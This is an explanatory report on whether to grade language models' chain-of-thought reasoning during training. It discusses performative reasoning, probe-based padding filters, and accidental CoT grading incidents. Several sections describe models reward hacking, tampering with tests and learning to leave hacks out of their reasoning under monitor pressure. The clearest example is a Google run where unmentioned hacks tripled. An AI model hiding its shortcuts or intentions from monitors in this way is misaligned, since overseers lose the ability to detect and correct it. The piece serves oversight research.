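Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, tested nine smaller open models on seven benchmarks. At each reasoning step, they estimated from the model's internal state the probability it assigned to the correct answer, and counted anything above 30% as commitment. They also checked whether the correct answer had appeared in the text by then. The two measures agreed on 61.9% of steps. They recorded 168,302 mismatches of several overlapping kinds, and 58.0% of these were steps during which the internal estimate barely changed.

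Most of those steps seem to have had little effect on the answer. When the researchers replaced them with text from elsewhere, accuracy changed by only 0.2 percentage points, while replacing neighbouring or random steps lowered it more. In another test, cutting the reasoning off at one of these steps gave accuracy 7.8 points higher than cutting it off at a random step. A random cut will often come before the model has reached the answer, which makes this gap less surprising.

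Li and colleagues also found that the internal and written answers tended to be further apart in the settings where writing out the reasoning helped accuracy most. This seems to contradict the finding that reasoning on hard questions is more genuine, though the correlation was moderate (−0.42) and depended heavily on one planning benchmark. The measures also differ. A model might need its first ten steps to solve a problem but score badly on agreement because it spends another twenty writing up the solution. Li and colleagues tracked only the correct answer, so their measure can't detect early commitment to a wrong one.

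Judges couldn't reliably recognise these steps by reading, which is worrying for a blended reward. Three AI judges who saw only the text largely agreed with one another, but they put 82% of the cases they inspected in a different category from the one the internal measurements indicated. Li and colleagues warn that process reward models may therefore reward fluent writing that comes after the answer.

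Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, used a test that needs no access to a model's internals: they removed one sentence of reasoning at a time and checked whether the answer changed. On grade-school maths, removing a sentence changed the answer of OpenAI's o4-mini 88% of the time and that of Claude Opus 4.6 only 5% of the time. Kimi K2.5 evidently needed written reasoning, since it got 2% of these problems right without it and 96% with it, but removing any one sentence changed its answer only about 1% of the time.

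A low figure on this test doesn't prove that the reasoning is empty. A careful solution may state an important fact twice or check a result by a second method. Removing any single sentence would then leave the answer unchanged.

### Styling the text for a grade

When asked for better reasoning, a model may mainly write more text. Basu and Chakraborty told DeepSeek-V3.2 to explain why each of its steps was necessary. It wrote an average of 17.6 steps instead of 12.3, but the share of steps that affected the answer rose only from 14.1% to 15.4%.

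That was an instruction, not a reward. Training gives a model far more opportunity to learn what earns a high grade, and models trained on rubric grades have learned to add unhelpful claims and self-praise. The danger may be greatest on easy questions. A model gets most of them right, so the reasoning grades alone often drive learning. Much of the text on these questions also comes after the model has settled on its answer, in which case the grades mainly train it to write up answers it already has. This is an inference from separate experiments, and a direct test would have to measure padding with and without a grade on the same questions.

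Writing for a reader isn't always deceptive. In the Good Judgment experiment, rationales scored on process persuaded more readers, though each update helped readers no more than an update prompted by other rationales. Those forecasters had to explain their reasoning to people who would use it, while a model in training only has to satisfy its judge.

### A penalty that taught silence

Google accidentally tested whether a model would leave its reward hacking out of its reasoning. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any production model, in which a penalty for reward hacking also applied to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the main results. During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more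 common. The share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of hacks rose in line with the signs of hacking, every 100 hacks at the start would have become 126 by the end. Unmentioned hacks would have quadrupled, from 11 to 46, while mentioned ones fell by only about 10%, from 89 to 80. The penalty would still have seemed to work to anyone who judged it by the reasoning alone, where hacking terms fell by 61%. That is much larger than the drop in mentioned hacks, perhaps because the model still mentioned many of its hacks but used fewer words about them.

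Google also examined a comparable run with the model's thoughts hidden. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant during training. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline in mentions, although it comes from one small comparison. It is weaker evidence that the penalty caused the 26% rise in signs of hacking, since models can learn to take more shortcuts without any penalty on their reasoning.

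Suppose an honest attempt at a task passes 60% of the time, a shortcut passes 90%, and a judge deducts 0.5 whenever the reasoning mentions a shortcut.

| Approach | Average reward without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Shortcut, mentioned | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Shortcut, not mentioned | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The penalty makes the open shortcut the worst choice and leaves the silent one as the best. It would favour honest work only if the model struggled to carry out shortcuts without writing about them. For example, if silent shortcuts passed just 50% of the time, the honest attempt would earn the most. The probe experiments suggest that this difficulty is more likely on hard tasks, where models seem to need their written reasoning, than on easy ones.

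Models also differ in how well they can control what they write. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro controls its chain of thought better than any current model, which developers didn't know when it came out because no benchmark for this existed yet.

*CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 paper from OpenAI, similarly found that adding a monitor of a model's reasoning to the reward could improve the model under light training pressure but led it to hide its intentions under heavy pressure.

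### Whether to grade the chain of thought

Some people would still grade the reasoning, because an outcome score can't discourage a shortcut that produces the right answer. If the reasoning describes guessing a formula or tampering with a test, ignoring it rewards behaviour the developer can see is wrong. Light pressure on the reasoning seems to help. When a program can check each step, a model can't earn the grade just by sounding careful.

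Leaving the reasoning ungraded doesn't guarantee that it will be informative, either. The reasoning of the forecasting model trained on Polymarket questions drifted into fragments and mixed languages when the model was rewarded only for outcomes. Basu and Chakraborty cite an experiment in which training on correctness alone made reasoning 10 to 14 points less faithful without reducing accuracy. Their own results suggest the opposite, since o4-mini and the DeepSeek-R1 models, which developers trained with reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, had some of the highest shares of necessary steps. But they compared finished models that differed in many other respects, so their results are weaker evidence about the effect of the training itself.

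The argument against grading the chain of thought is that developers need it to find out what a model is doing. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) says that monitoring the reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only actions and outputs. Grading the reasoning could make it less useful for monitoring, and this would be hard to notice, because reasoning that doesn't mention shortcuts looks the same whether the model has stopped taking them or stopped mentioning them. Google could tell the difference only because it had separate signs of hacking in the solutions.

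Developers who don't grade a model's reasoning can still act on what they read in it. If the reasoning shows that the model passes a programming task by editing the tests, they can lock the tests. This removes the incentive to take the shortcut without penalizing the model for disclosing it. Such fixes can still put some pressure on the reasoning, because a team that keeps changing its training until the monitor finds nothing may end up selecting a model that writes less about its shortcuts.

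The policy has also been hard to follow. OpenAI discovered that it had accidentally graded the chains of thought of several released models, including GPT-5.4 mini. Its analysis found no clear loss of monitorability but couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. OpenAI still expects that enough of this pressure would make reasoning less informative, and it still aims to avoid it. In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, a reviewer at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research concluded that the analysis removed about 80% of the extra concern the accident would otherwise have caused.

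Anthropic made a similar mistake in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. It was at least the company's second such incident. Redwood Research argues that the mistake significantly reduces confidence that the model's reasoning would reveal an intention to misbehave.

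OpenAI's and Google's findings don't necessarily conflict. Google's penalty targeted the behaviour that the reasoning would have revealed, so the model could directly increase its reward by not mentioning that behaviour. A grader that sees the reasoning but scores something else, such as helpfulness, would create a weaker incentive to hide anything. The strength and frequency of the pressure probably matter too, but no published experiment seems to have varied them enough to show how much grading is safe.

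Grading the reasoning is easiest to justify when a program can verify the steps and detecting deception matters little. It is hardest to justify when an agent has many ways to cheat and the outcome score is unreliable, because the agent's reasoning may be the only sign that something is wrong.

### Grading a separate explanation

A developer who wants readable reasons without training the chain of thought to please a judge can have the model write two texts. The model first reasons in a chain of thought that no judge sees. It then gives its answer and writes an explanation for readers, and the judge grades only the explanation. Forecasting tournaments already work this way, since forecasters write rationales for other people and the judges never see their private thoughts.

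Even if the judge can't see the chain of thought, its grade can still affect how the model reasons. Ordinary GRPO applies one advantage to every token in a response, so a high grade for the explanation would also reinforce the reasoning that came before it. The developer can instead calculate separate advantages for the outcome and the grade, then apply the outcome advantage to the chain of thought and the answer, and the grade advantage to the explanation. If a response is right but badly explained, training then encourages its reasoning and discourages its explanation.

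Grading the explanation may still influence the chain of thought when the judge can't see it, because the same model writes both. In the experiment that rewarded brevity only in right answers, short wrong answers also became more common. A habit of leaving awkward facts out of explanations could spread to the chain of thought in the same way. Google's comparison run is mildly reassuring, since mentions of hacking held steady when the thoughts were hidden from the judge.

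The main drawback is that the grade no longer shows how the model reached its answer. A model could copy a probability from a prediction market and then write a good explanation based on past cases. The judge would reward the explanation, and nothing would discourage the copying. The explanation would also have to be written after the answer was settled, like the performative reasoning that probes found on easy questions.

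Reasoning written for the judge is acceptable for many purposes. A reader can check a proof without knowing how anyone found it, and can check whether the past cases cited in a rationale are real and relevant. But an explanation written this way can't show whether the model used a forbidden source or tampered with a test, so developers would still need to monitor the chain of thought for that.

Developers could also compare a sample of explanations with the ungraded chain of thought and penalise explanations that don't match it. The penalty should apply only to the explanation. If it also applied to the chain of thought, the model could remove the mismatch by changing its reasoning to fit the explanation.

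### Filtering by probe

In *Drop the Act*, Parekh and Goyal (2026) tried to reduce padding without having a judge assess the text. Their method, ProFIL, uses a probe to decide which responses can earn a reward.

The probe's training labels came from interrupting a model after each reasoning step and making it answer. The first step at which it answered correctly was the commitment point, and every later step was labelled padding. The probe learned to recognise padding from the original model's activations. During GRPO training, a frozen copy of that model reads each new response, and the probe scores the copy's activations. If the average score is too high, the response gets no reward and its advantage is set to zero.

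Suppose a group has four responses: a right answer with little padding, a right answer with a lot, and two wrong answers with little. Ordinary GRPO gives both right answers an advantage of +1 and both wrong answers −1. With the filter, only the right answer with little padding earns a reward. Its advantage rises to +1.73, the wrong answers get −0.58, and the padded right answer gets 0, so training neither encourages nor discourages it.

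Parekh and Goyal compared ProFIL with ordinary GRPO on four kinds of task, using models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In the table, padding is the share of responses the probe flagged, except for tool use, where it is the average share of planning blocks.

| Task | Padding, GRPO → ProFIL | Accuracy, GRPO → ProFIL |
|---|---|---|
| Grade-school maths | 0.6% → 0% | 77.8% → 83.0% |
| Programming | 26.7% → 7.6% | 21.4% → 18.3% |
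| Tool use | 52.7% → 46.8% | 52.9% → 55.9% |
| MMLU-Redux | 1.6% → 0.8% | 62.4% → 62.4% |

The reductions range from 11% to 100%, but the 100% is a drop from three flagged responses to none among 500 maths problems. Because there was so little padding to remove, the filter may not explain the five-point gain in maths accuracy. The researchers trained one model per condition, so some of these results could be due to chance differences between runs.

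Programming is the most informative test because ordinary training left much more padding there. ProFIL removed most of it, but the final model solved about 24 of the 131 test problems, compared with 28 after ordinary GRPO. Parekh and Goyal also report that ProFIL had the higher peak accuracy during training, 37% against 30%, when they sampled several responses per problem. The final test is a fairer guide to the finished model, because picking the best of many checkpoints favours lucky results.

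The filter may have held back learning on the programming problems. After ordinary training, the most padded third of responses were right about 33% of the time, compared with only about 9% for the least padded third. Withholding the reward from padded responses therefore removes many of the successes a model could learn from. Some of the text labelled as padding could also be useful checking, since a model can't always identify a right answer when it first reaches it.

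Penalising length didn't work as a substitute for ProFIL. It made the programming responses shorter than ProFIL did, but the share of them flagged for padding rose to 37.4%. A model can evidently shorten its responses by cutting useful reasoning and keeping the repetition.

A model might also learn to fool the probe, as it can with a judge. Parekh and Goyal froze the probe and the copy of the model it reads, so the model in training can't lower its score by changing its own activations. It can still change its text, so the probe also grades text, but it was trained on when the answer became available rather than on what sounds good. To check for gaming, they interrupted responses from the trained models and labelled the padding again. The probe still perfectly separated padded programming responses from the others. GPT-4.1, which saw no probe scores, rated 73% of ProFIL's programming responses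 as free of padding, compared with 49% after ordinary training.

ProFIL doesn't address omission. A response that takes a shortcut without mentioning it and stops as soon as it has the answer would pass the filter and earn the full reward. The filter could also remove useful evidence if a model tends to admit shortcuts only after reaching its answer, because the admission would then count as padding.
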